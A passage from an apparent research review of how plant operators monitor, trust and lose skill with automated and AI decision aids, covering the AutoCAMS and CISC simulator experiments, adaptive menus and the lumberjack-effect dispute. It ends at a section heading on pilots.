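A decision support system creates a different monitoring problem, because the operator has to judge a diagnosis as well as notice a failure. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits until a valve blocks, a pipe leaks or a sensor fails. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator's task is more like supervising a process plant than the task in the flight simulation is.

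AutoCAMS also lets researchers measure how thoroughly volunteers check a diagnosis. Tank levels, flows and trend graphs stay hidden until the volunteer clicks on them, then appear for ten seconds each. The researchers listed the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded how many of them the volunteer opened. The list gives a clear standard for a complete check, but it does not establish whether a complete check is always worth the time.

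In an early experiment with this method, the aid gave some volunteers false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the errors later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they did not look at the process any more often while the aid was silent.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then studied the opposite kind of error. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring the instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training. The 100-minute test included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

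| In the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first unannounced fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second unannounced fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Experiencing faults prepared students far better than a warning did. The students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others at the second unannounced fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. With about a dozen people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first fault is too large to be explained by chance.

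Missed alarms did not lead most students to distrust the aid's diagnoses. By the 14th fault, the aid had twice failed to raise an alarm for each group, yet 74 per cent of all the students accepted its false diagnosis. Earlier work by Muir and Moray had found that distrust of one function of a system spreads to others, but people using AutoCAMS seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately.

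For the separator, this means an exercise with a level alarm that fails to sound might teach operators to scan the level and flows, but not to question a panel that reports a surge when a valve has jammed. They would need practice with wrong diagnoses as well. It is reasonable to treat the functions separately, since an aid can be good at detecting trouble and poor at explaining it. The problem arises when an operator who has seen no errors in one function concludes that it makes none.

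Students who had checked more of the relevant readings on earlier faults were more likely to reject the false diagnosis. Those who rejected it had opened 89 per cent of these readings, compared with 49 per cent among those who followed it. The students who checked more may also have been better at diagnosis, so checking may not fully explain the difference. Even among those who followed the false diagnosis, a fifth had opened every reading they needed to disprove it.

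In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey investigated that puzzle with 88 engineering students. Each student practised for about four hours without the aid and had to pass a test of manual diagnosis before taking part. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. For half the students, the aid also gave a false diagnosis at the start of the session.

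Of the 44 students who had experienced no earlier failure, 9 (20 per cent) followed the false diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5 per cent) who had experienced one. The benefit of experiencing a single failure lasted through as many as 20 correct diagnoses and about two hours of work. But because only two students in that group made the error, the true rate after such an experience could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. The result is enough to recommend the training, but it leaves considerable uncertainty about how reliably operators would catch bad advice.

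The results did not support the part of the theory that says correct advice gradually reduces checking. Students were no more likely to follow the false diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. Among those with no earlier failure, 3 out of 22 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses and 6 out of 22 after 5, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of readings that students checked did not fall significantly. The two-hour experiment could not show whether checking declines over months.

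Reichenbach and colleagues questioned the students immediately after the last diagnosis. Of the 11 who had followed it, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. Only one appears to have registered the contradiction and discounted it. The numbers are tiny, but they show how a rule that operators must open certain displays before accepting advice could fail. An operator could open every display without taking in the readings, and a log would still record a complete check.

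Far more people followed bad advice in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues than in the one by Reichenbach and colleagues. Bahner's students opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average, whereas even the less careful students in Reichenbach's study opened 92 per cent. The later study admitted only people who had passed the manual test, which may account for some of the gap. The procedures differed in other ways too, so no single cause stands out. Results within one simulation ranged from 4.5 to 74 per cent, which is a good reason not to quote any single figure for automation bias.

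*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people followed false advice even after practice with errors, but they also show that the right practice can greatly reduce the bias. If an aid keeps learning, its mistakes may change, so trainers would also find it hard to choose which errors to show.

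### Menus that change

Some of the best experiments on changing displays used ordinary office software. They involved no alarms or hazards, but they directly compared fixed screens, screens that users arrange and screens that rearrange themselves.

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere had 27 students select items from menus as fast as they could. Each menu had a short section at the top for four items the user was likely to need, and the study compared three versions of this section. In the static version, it always held the four items that occurred most often in the task. In the adaptable version, it started empty and students chose its contents. In the adaptive version, software changed its contents during use.

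The adaptive menu reserved two places at the top for items the student had chosen often and two for items chosen recently. When the student picked an item from the lower section, it moved to the top and replaced either the older of the two recent items or the less used of the two frequent ones, whichever the student had chosen less often. Anyone who read this rule could have predicted how the menu would change next, which is not true of most machine-learning systems.

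The students were significantly slower with the adaptive menu than with the static one. Under certain conditions, they were also slower with it than with the adaptable menu. The adaptable menu was about as fast as the static one, and most students preferred it overall.

The task somewhat favoured the static and adaptable menus over the adaptive one. The researchers had picked the four static items by counting the selections that the students were about to make, which no designer of a real screen could do. Students using the adaptable menu could arrange it after a practice run of 200 selections and then repeat the same 200, whereas an operator arranging a real screen doesn't know what will go wrong later. People outside the laboratory may also not customise an adaptable interface at all. Findlater and McGrenere cite a study of the Unix operating system in which users customised little because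 of time, difficulty and lack of interest, although a field study of Microsoft Word found that most people would customise it if the tools were easy to use.

Other experiments have favoured adaptation. One adaptive telephone directory was faster to use than a fixed one because it shortened the path to names people often looked up. Findlater and Gajos (2009) reviewed such results in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* and found that they depended on what changed and how often. Menus that changed their layout once could help, while layouts that could change after every selection slowed people down. These findings support the theory that a moving display disrupts practised scanning, but they also suggest that an interface could learn continuously while rarely updating its layout.

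Copying useful items to a separate area worked better than moving them there. Users were faster and preferred the copies, since they could still find everything in its usual place. However, they overlooked helpful copies on a toolbar between 7 and 19 per cent of the time. On the separator, an extra panel could repeat the valve position during a surge while the original reading stayed in place. An operator who overlooked the panel could still find the reading where they expected it.

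### Faster menus and forgotten functions

An interface should let operators work quickly on familiar tasks and also make them aware that rarely used readings exist. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) measured speed and awareness separately. They recruited 30 people who had never created a presentation in Microsoft PowerPoint and divided them into three groups of ten. One group began with the full set of 260 commands, and another with a minimal version that showed only 44. The third group saw the advanced commands marked as unavailable. After a simple task, everyone moved to the full version for a harder one.

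People with the minimal version found commands significantly faster in the simple task. At the end, the researchers showed everyone a list of 20 real commands that neither task had used, mixed with 5 invented ones, and asked which they remembered seeing. After a correction for guessing, people who had used the full version throughout recognised an average of 7.1 of the 20, compared with 3.1 for people who had started with the minimal version. Nine of the ten people who had started with the minimal version said they would rather keep using it than the full one.

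The effect on performance was less clear. When everyone had to use advanced commands in the harder task, people who had started with the minimal version took about as long as the others. Those steps were slow for all the groups, which may have hidden a small difference. Findlater and Gajos report later work in which adaptive menus that predicted users' needs accurately made people faster but less aware of unused features. They also report that a follow-up study found worse performance on new tasks. With less accurate menus, people were slower but more aware of those features. An adaptive interface may therefore reduce users' awareness of other features more as its predictions improve, because they have less need to look beyond what it predicts.

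Giving users control does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, Findlater reports that the conflict between easy access and awareness first emerged from interviews with long-term users of software they had customised themselves. An operator who removes a valve display from the screen may forget it as thoroughly as if the software had removed it.

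These findings apply only partly to plant screens. The PowerPoint novices had never seen the hidden commands, but a trained operator has learned what every reading on the separator means and will not forget the outlet valve after one shift, so the effect could be smaller. It could be about as large for new operators who learn the plant through a filtered screen, because they are more like the novices.

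In the menu experiments, people always knew what they were trying to do. A PowerPoint user who didn't know about a command could still search for one, because the instruction made the need obvious. But an operator may need a reading to discover that there is a problem at all, so these results don't measure the chance that someone will notice an unexpected change in a reading that the software has hidden.

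### From volunteers to operators

Most of the volunteers were students or members of the public with no more than a few hours of training. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Experience probably changes the size of the effect. An operator who has controlled separators for 20 years may recognise a false diagnosis at a glance, or may have seen so many correct ones that they barely check it.

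The sessions were also short. The longest continuous test with the AutoCAMS aid lasted about two hours, and the menu experiments took an hour or two including breaks. A control-room shift is several times longer, and an operator works thousands of shifts in a career. Sessions this short can show that ten minutes of manual control or one false diagnosis can change how people monitor, but not how often a plant would need to repeat the exercise.

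Students in the AutoCAMS experiments received €40 or €70, and a wrong repair harmed no one. Weighing the effort of checking against the loss it prevents, they had less reason to check than an operator beside a vessel full of oil and gas. But they also knew that researchers were recording them and had been told explicitly that the aid would make mistakes. Low stakes may make volunteers less careful than operators, and a fresh warning may make them more careful. The experiments give no way to tell which effect is stronger.

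The aids in these experiments failed far more often than a good industrial system would. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, the aid failed on 3 of 14 faults. Reichenbach and colleagues made failures rarer, but even their longest run had only 20 correct diagnoses before the last error. Suppose a plant's aid gives one false diagnosis in 1,000. At ten faults an hour, roughly the pace of their experiment, a volunteer would meet one error in 100 hours. An operator handling one real disturbance a week would meet one error in about 19 years.

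The aids were also simpler than current AI assistants. They named a fault and a remedy but could not answer questions. An assistant that answers questions might improve checking by directing the operator to the reading that would confirm or rule out the diagnosis. It might also give a persuasive explanation of a surge that never happened. The AutoCAMS method could test for both effects with few changes. Researchers could give two groups the same false diagnosis, let only one group question the assistant, and compare which readings the groups open and which repair they choose.

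## Control-room simulator experiments

A control-room simulator connects realistic screens to a computer model of a plant. Researchers can stage faults that would be too dangerous to cause in a working plant, choose when each one starts and record every click. The tasks are closer to an operator's job than those in the laboratory experiments, but the sessions are still short and the participants are often students.

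The EU-funded CISC project (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems) tested AI advice in a simulated chemical plant, with mostly engineering students as participants. A nuclear simulator study, in which professional crews used conventional automation, is central to a separate dispute over whether heavier automation makes failures worse. Neither experiment tested software that learned from its users.

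### A formaldehyde plant with four kinds of support

The simulated CISC plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. Participants ran it from three screens and could receive any of 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. As Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe, each person had 30 to 45 minutes of training and then faced three faults, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

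- The automatic control of the nitrogen that keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the power of the methanol pump in the meantime.
- A cooling fault sets off a flood of alarms. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the operator has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator deals with the cause.

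All participants faced the faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice or tiredness.

The 92 participants had an average age of 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers split them into four groups. The first had paper procedures and a plain list of alarms. The second had paper procedures and alarms coloured by priority (low, medium or high). The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same plus a panel of AI advice, so comparing it with the third shows what the AI added.

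### From a diagnosis to a number

The AI adviser uses an influence diagram to diagnose the fault and set a safe range for any adjustment, and a reinforcement-learning agent to propose an exact value.

An influence diagram is a network that links faults, readings, actions and outcomes by probabilities. The CISC team built much of theirs from the physics of the plant. In the methanol tank, nitrogen fills the space above the liquid, and its pressure *P* follows the ideal gas law:

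*P* = *mRT* / (*MV*)

Here *m* is the mass of the gas, *M* its molar mass, *T* its temperature, *V* its volume and *R* the gas constant. As the pump draws methanol out of the tank, *V* grows. If no nitrogen flows in, a 6 per cent increase in *V* lowers the pressure from a normal 102,000 pascals to about 96,200. In the diagram, loss of the tank is certain below 96,800 pascals.

The diagram detects faults from conflicts between facts. With the automatic control on, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. In the first scenario the control is on but the flow is far too low. A failed control valve would explain the conflict, so that is the diagnosis.

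Next, the software compares the possible actions. It looks ten minutes ahead in steps of one minute and calculates an expected utility for each action *a*:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *U*(*a*, *h*) × *P*(*h* | *a*, *e*)

The sum is over the possible outcomes *h*, where *U* is the value of an outcome (negative for a loss) and *P* is its probability given the action and the evidence *e*. The team put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a loss that size if the automatic control stays on, and a 1 per cent chance if the operator sets the flow by hand. The expected losses are $300,000 and $10,000, so the advice is to switch to manual.

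For the failed valve, the diagram recommends a manual flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. It gives a range because it sorts every variable into bands, and very narrow bands would make the calculation too slow. The specific number comes from the reinforcement-learning agent, software that learned by trying adjustments and receiving a lower score the further the process strayed from its target. The agent proposes 5.6, which the operator sees because it is inside the range. If the agent had proposed 8, the operator would have seen only the range.

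This check limits the harm the agent can do, which is sensible because nobody can easily inspect how the agent reaches its number. It does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the range depends on the diagnosis. In the second scenario, the diagram again identifies the control valve as the cause at first, and changes this to the main supply only when the flow is still too low ten seconds later. Until then, a number suited to a failed valve would pass the check even though the valve is not the problem.

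The advice changes with the state of the plant, and a box on the screen blinks at each change, but the system does not learn from the operator. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, list continuous adaptation to operators' feedback as future work. The experiment is therefore evidence about AI decision support, but only indirect evidence about interfaces that adapt to their users.

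### Faster work, with less understanding

The CISC team compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without it. In the first two scenarios, people with the AI were quicker both to take manual control and to make the required adjustment. In the third scenario, the groups did not differ significantly. The AI group also did better on "overall performance" in the first two scenarios, but the team defined this mainly by how quickly people cleared the alarm, so it largely repeats the result on speed.

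Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) looked at failures as well as speed in *Managing the unexpected*. The AI clearly made people faster, but the evidence that it made the plant safer is weaker. People with the AI had fewer alarms in the first two scenarios and less severe consequences in the second, but the proportion who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in any scenario.

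The team measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants completed the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire that takes their rating of how well they understood the situation and subtracts the amount by which the demands on their attention exceeded the attention they had to give. The groups did not differ significantly on this self-rating. During each scenario, researchers also asked participants three questions without pausing the simulation and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower on this measure.

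Both results can be right. Endsley argues that people judge their own awareness badly, and someone whose problem the AI has just solved may feel well informed. The CISC team suspects over-reliance on the AI, since people who work through a full procedure take longer but learn more about the fault. The team suggests keeping the AI for when time is short and encouraging operators to use the ordinary procedures otherwise.

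However, the researchers did not ask both groups the same questions.

| When | Question without the AI | Question with the AI | Score with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarms | Which of two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI's advice about? | Significantly lower |
| Planning a response | Why did the alarm sound, and what will you do? | What was the advice, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference |
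| After acting | What will now change in the system, and why? | The same question | Significantly lower |

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Experiment data* that the other groups mostly answered at the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, while the AI group answered right after particular actions.

The first two rows compare answers to different questions, so they are weak evidence of which group knew more. The third row is better evidence because both groups had to predict the effect of what they had just done. People with the AI did this less well, as one would expect if they had followed its advice without working out why it was right. The different timing could still have affected the scores, and the researchers scoring the answers could presumably tell who had the AI.

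The logs also offer a check for complacency because they record what participants opened. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference, in any scenario, in how many of the plant's section displays people opened with and without the AI. If the AI had led people to stop watching the plant, they should have opened fewer. People with the AI did open fewer written procedures in the first scenario, as expected when a panel already lists the steps. The AutoCAMS experiments showed that people can open a display without taking in its readings. Even so, the logs give little sign that people with the AI checked the plant less. Their lower scores may have come from thinking less about the readings.

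The AI's effect on workload was also weaker than the noticeable reduction the team reports in its summary. Participants with the AI reported less frustration, but their overall workload score did not differ significantly. Their heart rates were somewhat lower, but this result was borderline significant and depended on which statistical test the team used.

### One experiment, two conclusions

Abbas and colleagues appear to contradict the result on awareness. Their abstract reports that the AI increased it. A difference in samples cannot explain this, because they analysed the same experiment and give the same group sizes, 23 and 25. (They put the total at 47, although the groups add up to 48.)

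The result depends on which people are compared. Between the two groups Abbas and colleagues studied, the AI group averaged lower on both the self-rating and the live measure, and they say in their discussion that its awareness was lower. The increase appears only within the AI group, where people who followed the advice more closely, or acknowledged it more often, had higher live scores than other AI users.

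Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose people without the AI score 4 for awareness on average, while those with it average 3.5 if they follow its advice closely and 2.5 if they don't. Among people with the AI, close followers are then more aware than the rest, but both groups are less aware on average than people without it.

Even the pattern within the AI group may partly result from the questions asked. Participants who had read the advice carefully could probably say what it was about, even if they knew little about the tank. More capable participants may also have both understood the plant better and followed the advice more accurately. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that following an AI makes operators more aware.

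The abstract of the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025), still reports increased awareness, although the comparison between groups found the opposite.

### Advice that nobody needed to check

Eye-tracking showed that participants used the AI in different ways. Some looked only at its advice, others also followed its exact numbers, some ignored it in favour of the on-screen procedures, and some used the procedures to check it. Abbas and colleagues compared a few participants in pairs. In one pair, the participant who consulted both the AI and the procedures recovered more slowly and had more alarms and more severe consequences than the one who relied on the AI and its numbers.

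A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but it shows a limit of the whole experiment. The researchers treated the agent's numbers as the best possible and measured participants partly by how closely they followed them. Unlike the Berlin researchers with AutoCAMS, they did not plant a false diagnosis. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, *p*, the chance that the advice is wrong, was therefore close to zero. Checking the advice could take a participant time but was very unlikely to prevent a mistake.

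Participants in the experiment were in much the same position as an operator whose AI has been right for months. The experiment shows how people work with an AI while it keeps being right. It cannot show whether the AI group's weaker grasp of what would happen next would have made them slower to notice bad advice, which is the main reason that weaker grasp would matter in a plant.

The experiment also does not show how much each of the AI's two parts contributed, because no group received the influence diagram's ranges without the agent's exact numbers. A plant that wanted the simplest system that works could not tell from these results whether it needed the agent.

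### Predicting that an operator will fail

Abbas and colleagues propose extending the system from decision support to adaptive automation. The software would monitor the operator as well as the plant, estimate whether the operator was about to fail, and step in if so.

The prediction comes from a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a situation moves between a few states that can't be observed directly, each of which makes certain observations more likely. The observations were process readings, alarms and the participant's actions on the screens. The researchers used three hidden states, one of which matched the runs in which people failed. They report that in the alarm-flood scenario the model predicted failure with 95.8 per cent accuracy, in some cases well before it happened.

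They suggest that when the software predicts failure, it could warn the operator, inform a supervisor, check the operator's actions against expert standards, or offer to let the reinforcement-learning agent take control. The agent would act only after the operator agreed.

In the experiment itself, participants received advice and carried it out themselves, and the researchers fitted the prediction model to the recorded data. No prediction changed what anyone saw or did, and nobody handed control to the agent. The logs contained signs of trouble, but the experiment did not test whether intervening on those signs helps. Abbas and colleagues leave that to a later study with new participants.

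An accurate model can also give many false warnings when failures are rare. Suppose operators in a working plant fail in 1 disturbance out of 100, and the model is right 95.8 per cent of the time both for those who will fail and for those who will cope. In 1,000 disturbances, it would correctly flag about 10 operators and wrongly flag about 42, so about four out of five offers to take over would go to someone who was managing. Failures were much more common in the CISC alarm flood, so this problem would hardly have appeared there.

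Asking for the operator's consent is a reasonable safeguard, but a weak one, because the software makes the offer when it estimates that the operator can no longer cope. An operator in that state is poorly placed to decide whether the agent would do better, and may accept just because accepting is quick. Refusing also takes up time during an emergency.

### What the logs can predict

In a 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues applied the same idea to all four groups. A plant's control system can already record alarms and clicks. If those records were enough to spot an operator in difficulty, operators would not have to wear eye-trackers or brain sensors.

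The researchers analysed data from 87 of the 92 participants with two kinds of model. A Bayesian network, which represents variables and the probabilities that link them, predicted success or failure correctly 89.5 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability, was right 86 per cent of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. In an average test of 82 runs, 23 ended in failure. The network correctly predicted about 18 of these failures, missed about 5, and gave 3 or 4 false warnings.

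The best predictors were the scenario and the number of alarms, which measure little about the operator. The scenario sets the difficulty of the problem, and alarms multiply when a person is failing to control the plant. In the third scenario, the researchers counted a run as a failure if the reactor reached its very-high-temperature alarm, and the alarm count presumably included that alarm. They also counted alarms over the whole run, so the models were partly detecting failures that had already happened. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are static and plan to develop ones that update as events unfold.

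Two smaller findings bear more directly on supervision. Reaction time, which the AI had clearly improved in the first two scenarios, did not predict failure in either model, so taking manual control sooner does not seem to explain why some people succeeded and others failed. In the regression, people who opened more displays of the plant failed less often. Checking more displays may help people understand a fault, or people who are coping may have more time to check them. Designers should consider the first possibility when an interface directs operators straight to one recommended action.

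Amazu and colleagues also used the models to estimate each group's chance of success. Nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario. The two models gave different estimates for the hardest scenario.

| Support | Second scenario: network | Second scenario: regression | Third scenario: network | Third scenario: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, plain alarms | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
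| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

In the network model, people with paper procedures and prioritised alarms did best in the alarm flood, and the AI group did worse than everyone except those with plain alarms, but in the regression the AI group did best. Amazu and colleagues emphasise the network result and suggest that familiar, simple paper may have advantages in very complex situations.

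The data do not fully support that claim. The researchers' direct comparisons of failure rates in the third scenario showed a significant benefit from prioritising the alarms, but no significant benefit from moving procedures to a screen or adding the AI. In the version of the regression whose weights they report in full, the type of support has a single weight, which treats the four groups as equally spaced points on a scale. Such a model tends to show success rising or falling steadily from the first group to the last, and could easily miss a peak in the second.

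The experiments do show that the AI gave a clear advantage for single faults with a known remedy but no clear advantage in the alarm flood, the most difficult situation. Helping operators during an alarm flood is one of the main reasons for putting AI in a control room, but the evidence there was better for ranking the alarms, which is cheaper.

### Higher trees and harder falls

The CISC results resemble part of a well-known claim about the degree of automation, which is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine performs. According to the claim, a higher degree of automation improves routine work and reduces workload. But when the automation fails, people perform worse than they would have with less automation, because they have lost track of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

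The main evidence for this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by Onnasch and colleagues. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises its method. The meta-analysis covered 18 studies that had varied the degree of automation of a task and measured how well people did the task. Each study also had to measure either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or situation awareness before the failure. Taken together, the studies showed better routine performance and lower workload with more automation, but worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness.

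Hardly any studies of working operators in complex settings existed at the time, which Wickens and colleagues accept as an obvious drawback. The trade-off might appear only in simple tasks done by briefly trained volunteers. A professional who has spent years learning how a plant behaves may keep track of it even when a computer does most of the work.

In a study published online in 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning used data from a nuclear power plant simulator in which eight professional crews tested the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked manually in one condition and used a computerised procedure system, at three degrees of automation, in the others. During the tests, a valve failed to close and the crews had to deal with it.

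Crews with more automation did not handle the valve failure significantly worse, and their situation awareness was better on the researchers' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Five objections

Wickens and three colleagues raise five objections in their reply. Three of the four had also worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own model, but readers can judge most of the objections from the study's design.

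The most important limitation is that the failure occurred in a plant valve, while the computerised procedure system, whose degree of automation the researchers had varied, kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults may well improve their handling of a stuck valve, and a more automated one may help more. This does not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the system itself stops working, recommends a wrong step or fails to report a critical condition.

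If the separator's outlet valve jams, the decision support system may correctly report the jam or wrongly report a surge. An experiment that tests only correct reports cannot show how operators would cope with a wrong one.

The study also did not measure routine performance. The model predicts that crews will perform better in normal running and worse when the automation fails, and testing for that trade-off requires measuring both.

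Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of awareness, in which crews judged how important various process parameters were in a given state of the plant. An operator could know that a relief valve matters a great deal without knowing whether it is open or closed, but noticing a failure requires knowing its current position. The measure may therefore have reflected general knowledge of the plant, which professional crews have regardless of what the automation is doing.

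The crews' opinions were less favourable to automation. Their ratings of out-of-the-loop problems followed the pattern the lumberjack model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because measured performance had not declined. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight. This is the least convincing of the objections, because operators may simply expect heavy automation to cause such problems, although they can also sense that they are losing track of the process before it affects their work.

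The last objection is that eight crews may be too few. A simple comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, somewhat more than one standard deviation of the differences between conditions. A smaller loss could matter in a nuclear plant and still go undetected, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

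Together, the objections show that the nuclear study did not refute the lumberjack effect, but they do not establish that the effect occurs in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues call that question open and encourage more research like Jamieson and Skraaning's.

The nuclear study is still useful to plant managers because crews in any plant have to deal with stuck valves and tripped pumps while their support systems are working normally. The study found no sign that more automated procedures made crews worse at this. That finding does not show how well crews would cope if the procedure system itself were wrong.

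### Which part failed

In the CISC experiment, as in the nuclear study, the plant failed while the support worked, so the experiment does not test the lumberjack effect.

| What goes wrong | What it tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether automation helps with routine work | The 18-study meta-analysis |
| The plant, while the support is right | Whether the support helps people manage faults | The CISC experiment; the nuclear study |
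| The support | Whether people notice and recover without it | The meta-analysis; the AutoCAMS experiments |
| A learning interface, after months of good service | Whether long use has changed the operator's checking or skill | Neither the CISC experiment nor the studies in the lumberjack dispute |

As the second row shows, support did not significantly harm people's handling of a plant fault in either experiment. Awareness fell in the CISC experiment and rose in the nuclear one, but these results don't contradict each other because the measures differed so much. For the most useful CISC question, participants had to predict what their action would do next, while those in the nuclear study had to identify which parameters were important. Someone could identify the important parameters and still predict badly. The professional crews in the nuclear study also knew their process already, whereas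 most CISC participants had learned theirs that day.

An experiment to settle the dispute would vary how much of the work the support system did for professional crews, measure the crews' routine performance, and then have the system give a wrong instruction. Researchers would ask all the crews the same questions, at the same moments, about the current and future state of the plant. CISC's simulator could run a version of this with one software change. For example, the support system could report a failed control valve when the main nitrogen supply had failed, and never correct itself. Participants would catch the error if they had noticed that manual adjustment was not restoring the flow, but not if they were waiting for the next instruction.

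### Showing what the automation is doing

If automation does harm by reducing operators' awareness, a plant can automate less. It can also keep the automation and show operators what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, which researchers call automation transparency. Transparency might let a plant keep the routine benefits of a high degree of automation with less loss of awareness.

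The CISC adviser was fairly transparent. It named the fault, warned of the possible consequences and listed the steps to take. Users who found its advice easier to understand tended to score higher on the live measure of awareness. This is encouraging but weak evidence that transparency helps. Participants rated the explanations only after finishing all three scenarios, and those who understood the plant better may have found any explanation clearer. No group received the same advice without the explanation, so the experiment could not isolate the explanation's effect.

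The CISC team proposes another display, showing the likely result of following the advice. The influence diagram already forecasts the next ten minutes, so it could supply the information. For the nitrogen fault, the screen might show the tank pressure returning to normal at a flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour and continuing to fall if the operator did nothing. This would help AI users predict the effect of their own actions, which they did less well. They could also compare the forecast with the actual pressure. If the pressure did not rise as forecast, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

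Because the forecast is based on the same diagnosis as the advice, it would have to appear beside the actual pressure, and preferably beside a reading the AI had not used. The team also warns against showing everything the diagram can calculate, since operators in an alarm flood already have too much to read.

### What an hour at a simulator leaves out

Each CISC participant used the AI for less than an hour in total, and Amazu and colleagues note that the experiment measured only immediate effects on operators. The nuclear crews had years of experience in their jobs, but the study compared degrees of automation within a simulator exercise and did not follow crews who had worked with one degree of automation for a year.

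Neither the CISC experiment nor the studies in the lumberjack dispute tested people who had used a learning interface for months before it made a serious error. Both the operators' habits and the software could change over that time, which a short experiment with a fixed system cannot show. Participants in the CISC experiment had lower awareness, but they had no time to develop habits or lose skills. The reduction could be larger or smaller in an operator who has had a year to learn what the AI gets wrong.

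## How fast unused operating skills fade

Deskilling takes longer to develop than any of the simulator experiments lasted. Some researchers study it with retention studies, in which people learn a task, stop doing it for weeks or months and then try again. Others compare how well professionals work unaided before and after their employer introduces AI.

None of this evidence comes from an adaptive industrial interface. The process-control experiments only impose a period without practice, the research on pilots concerns conventional automation, and the doctors used AI that gave advice but did not adapt to them.

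"Operating skill" covers several abilities, which may fade at different rates. On the separator, they are:

- **Hand control:** moving the outlet valve far enough, at the right moment, to steady the level.
- **Recall of procedures:** remembering how to restart the vessel after a trip, with every step in order.
- **Diagnosis of unfamiliar faults:** working out that the level sensor has stuck when no procedure describes the symptoms.

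New operators who have always had an AI panel may never acquire these operating skills, so testing them before and after a gap in practice would show no loss.

### How researchers measure forgetting

In a retention study, researchers train people to a set standard, record their performance, keep them away from the task and then test them again without help. To compare different tasks, they often express the change as

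*d* = (average score after the gap − average score before it) / standard deviation

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost no skill within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations (*d* ≈ −1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, a person of average ability would then perform worse than about 92 per cent of newly trained people. Physical tasks held up better than cognitive ones. These results show the general course of forgetting, but they average over such varied tasks that a refinery cannot use them to predict how long its own operators will remember a start-up.

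A single session cannot measure deskilling because people don't forget a skill in an hour. If volunteers struggle when an experimenter switches off their AI, they may have lost track of the process or may never have learned the task properly. A retest months later needs more than one attempt to distinguish people who still have the skill but are slow to recall it, and so recover on the second or third try, from those who have to learn it again.

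### What pilots kept and what they lost

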